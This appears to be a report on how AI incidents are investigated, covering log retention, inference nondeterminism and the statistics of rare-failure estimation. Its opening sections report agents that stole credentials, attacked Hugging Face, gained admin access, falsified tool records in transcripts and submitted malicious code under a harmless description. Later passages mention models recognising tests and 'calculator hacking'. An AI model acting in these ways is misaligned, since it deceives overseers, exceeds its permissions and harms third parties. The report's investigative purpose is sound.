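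Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the later message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July they had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to do so.

The agents also tampered with the transcripts. At least 96 of those in the final set, more than 7%, contained falsified tool records, meaning commands or results that did not match what had happened. Every example the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. But an earlier search for deception had missed the practice completely, and the later search still missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

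If an agent can access the software that records a tool's output, investigators need a second copy of that output from somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the tool provider's own log. Most investigators would assume the record is accurate, even if they knew the agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong, because the record normally comes from ordinary software that the agent doesn't control.

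### What the investigators could not check

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. At their request, OpenAI also raised the limit on this analysis from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst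 didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Both claims seem right. A developer facing a 15-day deadline after an incident of this size would also have to choose between fast, unreliable reading with AI and almost no reading.

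GPT-5.6 Sol was also a participant. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and it had cooperated with other agents in work that it had recognised as out of bounds. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have caught one. They list several other possibilities that they could not rule out:

- subtler falsification of tool records than the tests they found;
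- successful editing or deletion of transcripts after the fact;
- material changes to the message board before OpenAI copied it;
- a small amount of activity by models other than the two they identified.

Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either. They could learn about the model only from records of its past behaviour. They couldn't test a suspected cause as an engineer normally would, by giving the model the same task in a changed setting and comparing the results.

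OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents had compromised its systems. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions.

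Critics have objected that an investigation on these terms can't be called independent, because the company under investigation controlled the scope, the data, the computing credits and whether the investigators would be invited back. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about incentives. They write that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

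The criticism is strongest on training and safeguards, which the agreement did not allow the investigators to examine. It is weaker on the completeness of the records, because the investigators' own test showed that OpenAI's first selection was inadequate, and OpenAI then supplied a much better one. A further criticism, that a model involved in the attack should not have analysed the evidence, is harder to answer. A model from another company would have been a useful check on part of the data, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

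### Keeping more records and protecting privacy

Most of the OpenAI transcripts recorded agents working on artificial tasks, so reading them revealed little private information, but a pharmacy's logs contain names, illnesses and medicines. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents handle enough of people's daily business, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Deployers would then hold detailed records of many people's lives, which they or a government could abuse.

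Data protection law also limits what companies may keep, and Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty about liability can discourage them from documenting incidents fully. Even when records exist, investigators may not have full access to them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to user conversations when debugging faults.

One proposal is to keep logs for longer when the use is riskier. Ezell and colleagues suggest doing this when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's accounts or handles content related to weapons. Chan and colleagues would also vary the level of detail, from high-level summaries to a complete record for agents in high-risk settings. They point out that some logs should outlast the agent, because its effects may appear late or a user may start a new agent with the same memory. The weakness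 of these proposals is that somebody has to identify the risky uses beforehand, which is easy for a medication assistant but harder for a general chatbot that one user in a thousand asks about a missed dose.

Another approach is to keep the records and restrict who can see them. Chan and colleagues distinguish between aggregated, de-identified and identifiable information, and suggest giving an investigator the least detailed kind that is sufficient. For identifiable records, a third party could decide whether the investigator's need is compelling. Anthropic offers American healthcare customers a similar option. Instead of zero retention, they can let the company keep data under encryption, access controls and audit logging.

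De-identified logs would work well for counting how often the assistant gave the bad advice. They are less suitable for an exact rerun, because removing a patient's age or the name of her medicine changes the input, and the model may answer differently. An investigation may therefore need a large set of de-identified logs to measure the extent of the problem and a small set of complete conversations to reproduce it.

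Developers can also monitor conversations in real time without storing them. Chan and colleagues consider this most suitable for violations of clear rules, because the software has to decide immediately whether something is wrong. Such monitoring would not help with a problem that nobody recognised until a patient reached hospital.

A third option is to leave the records with the customer. OpenAI offers a form of zero retention in which the customer sets up its own storage and OpenAI runs automatic safety checks. This preserves a copy without OpenAI storing the text, but the developer depends on the customer's cooperation when a deadline is close.

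### Who would have to supply what at the pharmacy

No single company could reconstruct the pharmacy's conversation from its own records.

| Supplier | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy | The patient's full conversation and any stored memory; the assembled input, if the scaffolding saved it; the system prompt before and after the edit, with the time of the change; the version of the scaffolding code; the settings it sent with the request; the database's response as it arrived |
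| Developer | The exact model version that answered, and when the pharmacy's traffic moved to it; its own copy of the input and output, if it kept one; the model's reasoning; the remaining sampling and serving settings; a list of changes between the two versions; a working copy of the old version |
| Database provider | The request and its response; the old and new formats, with the time of the switch; the text of the drug's entry on that day; any errors or refused requests |

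The companies also have to match the three sets of records, which is simple if the records share an identifier. OpenAI's feedback form already lets users attach a conversation ID so that staff can find the right logs. Without a shared identifier, the companies would have to match by time. At 20,000 conversations a day, the assistant averages about 14 a minute, so if two clocks differ by a minute, a dozen or more conversations are possible matches.

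If the pharmacy has a zero-retention contract, the developer can supply the model and its settings but no text. The pharmacy might still rebuild the input by running the old version of the scaffolding on the stored messages, the right system prompt and the database's response. But if the pharmacy discarded that response, and the database provider has since corrected the drug's entry without keeping the earlier text, nobody can reproduce the input.

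## Why the same input can produce a different output

Suppose the developer recovers everything the pharmacy's assistant received in the hospital patient's conversation, sends it to the same model version and gets correct advice about the missed dose. The developer can't conclude that the complaint was wrong or that the fault has gone, because a language model can answer the same input differently. Much of this variation is deliberate, and the rest comes from rounding errors in the hardware's arithmetic, which are harder to remove.

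### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

How random the pick is depends on the temperature. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

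*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A lower temperature makes the likeliest tokens even likelier. Suppose that at temperature 1 the assistant's next word is "skip" with a probability of 90%, "take" with 8% and "double" with 2%. At temperature 0.5 these become about 99.2%, 0.8% and 0.05%. The same model would then write "double" at this point about once in 2,000 answers instead of once in 50. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which here is "skip".

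An investigator might set the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable. In this example, that would hide the fault, because the bad advice appears only when the software picks an unlikely word.

At temperatures above zero, the software needs random numbers. It might draw a number between 0 and 1 and write "skip" if the number is below 0.90, "take" if it is between 0.90 and 0.98, and "double" if it is higher. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A developer who has the full input, the model, the settings and the seed should be able to reproduce the patient's answer exactly. In practice this often fails, sometimes even at temperature zero, when the software uses no random numbers.

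### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round most numbers to fit a fixed amount of memory. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bf16, which can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Since 257 lies exactly halfway between its neighbours, a tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

- (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each addition produces 257 and the computer rounds it back down;
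- 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, because the two ones make 2 before any rounding happens.

A model's logits come from an enormous number of additions, so they also depend slightly on the order.

The order in turn depends on how busy the server is, because servers process requests from many users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, adding four numbers for a request. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the work between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests arrive together, each unit handles whole requests and adds each request's numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The user can't see or control which of these happens.

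The type of GPU and the choice of kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, can also affect the output. Software libraries pick different kernels for different hardware, and these kernels may add numbers in different orders.

Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how the GPU schedules its parallel threads, which would make the order unpredictable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) disputes that this is the main cause. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. It argues that a server would normally give identical results for an identical batch, and that outputs vary mainly because the batch varies.

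The disagreement matters to investigators because, if the order were random, no record could make an exact replay possible. If the order depends on the batch, a record of the batch would be enough in principle, although the server would have to log the batch's size and layout at every token.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

At temperature zero, a rounding error changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words.

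Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, and the answers diverge. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of 350 requests run one at a time with the outputs of the same requests run on a server that was handling several at once. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and in most cases a second difference followed almost immediately.

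Thinking Machines Lab measured how many different answers this can produce. It gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. But if "skip" and "double" were almost equally likely, the advice a patient received could depend on how many other people were using the server.

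Longer outputs are much harder to repeat. If each token has a probability *p* of changing, the probability that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is about 18% for 200 tokens and 63% for 1,000. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and estimates *p* by comparing the gap between the top two tokens with the size of the rounding errors. Its predictions were typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the measured divergence. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up.

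Cooper and colleagues ran three small open models on three types of NVIDIA GPU at temperature zero. Outputs differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's outputs differed across the combinations on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. Switching from bf16 to a more precise 32-bit format reduced this to 2.2%, but 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time. The same model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest also varied across the 12 combinations, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems.

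These experiments used open models on hardware the researchers controlled. Commercial models may have quite different rates, but their servers also batch requests and round numbers.

Some unexplained differences come from unnoticed changes in the input rather than rounding errors. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard template inserted the current date into the system prompt, so when their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs received different inputs. Up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs in tests that showed no divergence once the researchers held the date constant. An investigator who reruns the patient's conversation a week later could make the same mistake if the pharmacy's scaffolding adds the date automatically.

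### Deterministic serving and what it costs

A developer can remove the effect of the batch by using batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them for the Feynman prompt, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents SGLang's mode, and vLLM's works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. Both modes are slower than ordinary serving because the programs can no longer split up the GPU's work in whichever way is fastest.

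| Measured by | Test | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers from a small model on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26; 55 before the lab improved one kernel |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode with a small model | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, with one deterministic request in a batch of 11 | 56% fewer tokens per second for the whole batch |
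| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode with three large models | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

A developer whose system loses 24–36% of its speed needs roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as many machines to serve the same users. At a loss of 74%, it needs almost four times as many. Few developers would pay for the extra machines to cover every conversation just because one conversation might later need an investigation.

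LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, adds less overhead when only some requests need determinism. It generates tokens at normal speed, checks them in groups of a fixed size and redoes any that don't match. Only requests marked as deterministic are checked. In the batch of 11, this kept the speed within 3% of ordinary serving. A pharmacy could mark every question about medicines, but someone would have to decide in advance which uses to mark, as with proposals to keep longer logs for risky uses.

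CoRun processes each new prompt by itself, then pads every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. It produced 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It wastes computation when few requests are active, so it suits an investigator rerunning thousands of stored conversations better than a chat service with little traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested its determinism on only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens, far fewer than the 102 tokens that matched in the Feynman experiment. But they also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which can reveal rounding differences before they change a word.

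Existing deterministic modes don't always work as their name suggests. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) defines serving as deterministic only if, under a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and random-number state produce exactly the same logits and tokens at every position that both runs reach. It reports tests of vLLM's and SGLang's modes in two configurations each. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches, including when only the batch changed, so a developer should test its own model before relying on a deterministic mode. A mismatch in the logits doesn't necessarily change a token, so these results don't show how often users would have seen a different answer.

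Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than ordinary serving. They also point out that a deterministic server can still be wrong. A flaw in the serving stack, such as the compiler fault Anthropic found in 2025 in the stack serving Claude, could produce the same bad output every time.

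Most of these guarantees end when the hardware or software changes. CoRun's, for example, requires the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs. Cooper and colleagues' system is an exception because it fixes the order of most additions across different GPUs. It eliminated differences between three generations of NVIDIA GPU in 11 of 12 tests, and in the twelfth only one problem still gave different outputs. It hasn't been shown to work on other makers' chips.

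### What commercial APIs promise

Most deployers use a developer's servers and can't choose the kernels. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes two features that help customers get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs from the chat completions interface. Customers can set a seed, and each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI, the fingerprint changes when the customer changes the request's settings or when the company updates its servers' numerical configuration, which may happen a few times a year.

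OpenAI promises only its best effort to make outputs repeatable. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs will mostly be identical, but there is a small chance that they differ. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when everything matches. The software company LangChain likewise describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

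OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the chat completions interface marks it as deprecated and that the newer Responses interface doesn't have it. This is a customer's account, not a company announcement.

Deployers should still save the fingerprint wherever an interface returns one. If the pharmacy's rerun has a different fingerprint from the patient's conversation, something in the settings or OpenAI's servers has changed, and a different answer is less surprising. But the fingerprint only labels a configuration, so a customer can't use it to restore the old one.

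### What an investigator may want to reproduce

"Reproducing the failure" can mean three different things, and deterministic serving is necessary for only some of them.

| Aim | Needed besides the model and its full input | Role of deterministic serving |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the identical output | Sampling settings, seed, and the original hardware and serving software | Makes replay reliable if the original request also ran under it |
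| Recover the same distribution of outputs | Sampling settings | Not needed |
| Re-create an agent's run | Every tool result in order, or a working copy of the environment | Keeps the agent on the recorded path |

In the pharmacy case, an identical replay adds little, because the saved transcript already shows what the assistant wrote. Identical replay is most useful for finding bugs in the serving stack, but it also gives engineers a baseline without random variation. If they change one sentence in the system prompt and the output changes, they know the edit caused it. The edit still may not have fixed the fault, because even an irrelevant change in wording can alter which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

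Switching on deterministic serving after an incident doesn't make an identical replay possible. If the patient's request ran on an ordinary server, her answer depended on the batches the server processed while generating it and on the random numbers the server drew. Unless someone recorded these, a deterministic rerun gives a repeatable answer that may differ from the one she received. Even if the original request ran in a deterministic mode, the developer may have replaced the hardware or updated the kernels since. To keep identical replay possible, the developer would have to preserve a working copy of the old serving stack along with the old model.

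Recovering the distribution means finding out how often the assistant gives the bad advice under the same conditions. This is probably the more important question for the pharmacy, because the answer shows whether the fault affects one patient in 50 or one in 5,000. The developer can estimate the rate without the original seed or batch by sending the same input many times with different seeds and counting the bad answers. The rarer the bad answers are, the more runs it needs.

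Some evidence suggests that averages over many answers vary much less than individual answers when serving conditions change. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled answers to each contest problem, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. With 64 answers per problem, it was 0.4 points. The comparison with their temperature-zero figure of 9 points isn't exact, because that figure also covered two types of GPU. Average accuracy is also easier to estimate than the rate of a rare and dangerous answer.

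If the transcript was saved, the developer can also feed the patient's conversation and the recorded answer back into the model and calculate the probability of each recorded token, without waiting for the model to write that answer again. If "double" had a probability of 30% at that point, the advice was not a rare event. Qin and colleagues use a similar procedure to compare logits in their tests. However, the calculation covers only one wording, and the assistant could give the same bad advice in many others.

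Re-creating an agent's run is harder because its input keeps changing as it works. After each command, the scaffolding adds the result to the text the model reads next. If a website or database the agent used has changed since the incident, the model soon reads different text in a rerun. Deterministic serving doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the model responds consistently to the same text.

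Investigators can avoid the changed website by feeding the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it use the live tools. Deterministic serving helps because, if the model, the input and the original serving conditions are the same, the agent issues the same first command, receives the recorded result and then issues the same second command. Without deterministic serving, one changed token may produce a command that the agent never issued in the original run, and the recording contains no result for it. Cooper and colleagues list debugging agents among the uses of deterministic replay, but their experiments cover only single answers to benchmark questions.

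A recording also can't show what would have happened under different conditions. To learn whether a clearer instruction would have stopped an agent from deleting a customer's files, the developer must rerun the agent with that instruction and let it act differently. The tools then have to respond to commands that aren't in the recording, which requires a working copy of the environment from before the deletion.

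Reproducing a run is harder still when several agents work together. To rerun one of the OpenAI agents that used the shared message board in July 2026, investigators would need to know which messages it read and when. To test whether the group would have behaved differently, they would have to run the other agents too. The order in which the agents posted could then change the result, even if every model were deterministic.

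## How many repeat runs confirm or rule out a behaviour

A single rerun of the hospital patient's conversation proves very little, so the developer has to estimate the share of runs under fixed conditions in which the assistant tells her to double the dose.

### Seeing the behaviour at least once

Suppose the bad advice appears with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all give good advice is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the bad advice at least once, this must equal 0.05, so

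*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

It takes about 300 runs to confirm or rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs, and about 3,000 for one that occurs once in 1,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is about models that succeed 99.999% of the time, which means they fail once in 100,000 runs. Checking for that failure rate would take about 300,000 runs, and the paper calls the number needed for tight bounds on such rates prohibitively large.

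The same equation shows what a series of clean runs can rule out. If *n* runs produce no failure, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 2,000 of the pharmacy's 200,000 conversations were about missed doses, a 1% rate would mean bad advice to 20 patients.

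Failing to reproduce a behaviour doesn't refute a genuine transcript of it. Either the behaviour is rare or the reruns differ from the original in some way that matters, such as a missing tool result, and the reruns alone can't show which.

Reproducing the behaviour once proves that it can happen under the tested conditions, but gives only a rough estimate of how often. If the bad advice first appears on run 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 9%. Ten failures in 10,000 runs narrow the range to 0.05–0.18%.

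### Telling two rates apart

Investigators often want to compare two rates, for example before and after a repair. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs in each condition.

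| Rate | Runs to see it at least once (95%) | Runs in each condition to tell it from double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 235,000 |

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. A repair that cuts the rate from 20% to 1% would show up in roughly 40 runs per condition. An investigator can therefore confirm within hours that a repair has stopped a common failure, but may need weeks to learn whether it has halved a rare one.

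### Days and money

The cost depends mostly on how long each run takes. For illustration, the table below assumes that a short chat takes 10 seconds and costs 2 cents, that an agent run takes four hours and costs $20, and that the developer can run 100 of either at once.

| Runs | Short chats | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 seconds, $6 | 12 hours, $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 5 minutes, $60 | 5 days, $60,000 |
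| 4,600 (2,300 in each of two conditions) | 8 minutes, $92 | Nearly 8 days, $92,000 |
| 30,000 | 50 minutes, $600 | 50 days, $600,000 |

On these assumptions, a developer that starts immediately can finish 1,800 agent runs in 72 hours. If none of them fails, it can rule out a failure rate above about 0.17%. More machines would reduce the time, but each parallel run also needs its own copy of the environment.

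For chats, checking the answers may take longer than generating them. A pharmacist who reads one answer a minute needs 50 hours to read 3,000. A second model can grade them in minutes, but when failures are rare, many of the answers it flags may be false alarms. If it wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, then 3,000 runs of a one-in-1,000 behaviour will produce about three false alarms and three real failures. Somebody has to read every flagged answer, and a sample of the others to see what the grader misses.

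### Why these counts are too optimistic

The formulas assume independent runs. Runs can fail or succeed together if they share a faulty server, a tool that was down for an hour or a small set of test questions. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Suppose the developer tests 30 patients' questions ten times each, and *ρ* is 0.5. Its 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and with no failures the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

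The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an extreme case of runs influencing one another. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on a shared message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 users' credentials on 10 July and posted them there, so agents in later runs could use them. The proportion of these agents that joined the attack therefore isn't an estimate of how often an agent working alone would do so.

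Repeat runs can also miss a behaviour because they test the wrong prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million tries, but one paraphrase raised this to 19%. Even a million clean runs of the hospital patient's exact question would be weak evidence of how the model would answer a patient who phrased it differently.

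The difficulty of the task also matters. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An investigator who reran only tasks that models had solved might have seen almost none of the behaviour.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such a test. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's scaffolding and system prompt. A developer that expected a 1% rate and planned 300 runs would then need at least 30,000. The result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means that a rerun with the wrong scaffolding could easily miss the behaviour.

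### Forecasting failures that tests have not reached

Because finding rare failures by repetition takes so many runs, researchers have looked for ways to learn about them from fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the "elicitation probability", the probability that a particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces it once in 10,000 tries looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still carries information about risk.

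The method takes the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending that line forecasts the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

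Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. But they assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which is often untrue when an incident began with an unusual request.

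A forecast that relies on the wrong prompts can be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

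The paper explains that if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, the line describes only the other prompts. No forecasting method can recover the missing information if common prompts reveal little about rare ones. The paper proposes training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast, which greatly reduced the forecasting errors. This could help before a release, but after an incident it would change the model under investigation.

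### Making failures common and correcting the count

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a single prompt produces a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model writes an answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and with 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

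This method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it on its own model but a deployer such as the pharmacy could not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small open models answering single questions without intermediate reasoning, so it is unknown whether the savings would hold for an agent run of several hours.

The correction can also fail without warning. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, the sample may miss that kind of failure and the estimate will be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights can become extremely large and make the estimate collapse, even when the altered model fails often.

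*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that blends two models, and a commenter on the post gives an example of how its estimates can go wrong. If the second model has learned to insult people with the word "numbskull", blending it in makes that insult more common without making "buffoon" more common. An estimate based on "numbskull" would then understate how often the original model insults people.

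*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, which removes the mismatch that comes with using a second one. The method periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activity. If that activity is a poor signal, it would still direct sampling towards the wrong answers.

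### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also test the model on real user requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with one model, removed everything after a chosen user message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI releases.

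Using real conversations also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test, and recognising one could change its behaviour. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the production rate.

The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a one-in-1,000 problem from a one-in-100,000 problem. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. It was more useful where rates changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

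The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been that the replay environment did not match production. Two failures in 100,000 independent runs would normally rule out a rate above about 6 per 100,000, so the usual statistics would have wrongly excluded the actual rate.

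Even replays of this size can miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of about 700,000 conversations would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, they could rule out only those that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations, or one in 35,000. They also warn that a replay of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

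For agents, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. An investigator could use the same approach when the original environment no longer exists, if someone saved enough of it.

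### What a successful search shows

Investigators under time pressure often search for the failure instead of sampling at random. They might reword the patient's question hundreds of times, keep the wordings that bring the model closest to giving bad advice, and reword those again. A successful wording proves that the model can produce the behaviour and gives engineers an example to work on, but it doesn't show how often users meet it. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find cases too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place.

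Suppose a search finds a wording that produces the bad advice in 30% of runs. That wording adds 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate if one missed-dose question in 10,000 resembles it, and 3 percentage points if one in ten does. Developers need data on real use to know which case they are in. The rule of three doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search, because its attempts aren't a random sample of what users ask.

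### Wording the result

An incident report should give the number of runs and the conditions alongside the result, because "could not reproduce" may mean three attempts or 30,000.

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| *k* failures in *n* runs | "Reproduced in *k* of *n* runs under these conditions" | "Affects *k*/*n* of users" |
| No failures, but the conditions may differ from the original | "Not reproduced in *n* runs" | "The model does not do this" |
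| No failures in *n* independent runs, with matching conditions and a representative sample of prompts | "Ruled out above a rate of about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, for this use" | "Ruled out" |
| A failure found by searching | "The model can do this when given this input" | Any rate in use |

After 300 clean reruns of the patient's conversation, the pharmacy's developer could write "not reproduced in 300 runs". If it had also confirmed that the model, settings and full input matched the original, it could rule out a rate above about 1% for that conversation. To say the same about missed-dose questions in general, it would need a clean run on each of 300 such questions drawn at random from the logs.

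## Finding which part of the system caused the failure

The pharmacy's developer might learn from repeat runs that the assistant gives the bad advice in 4% of missed-dose conversations, but not whether to repair the model, the prompt or the database tool. To find that out, the developer has to list the possible causes, change one part of the system at a time and see whether the rate changes. The failure may also have required several causes together, in which case removing any one of them would have prevented it.

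### Listing the possible causes

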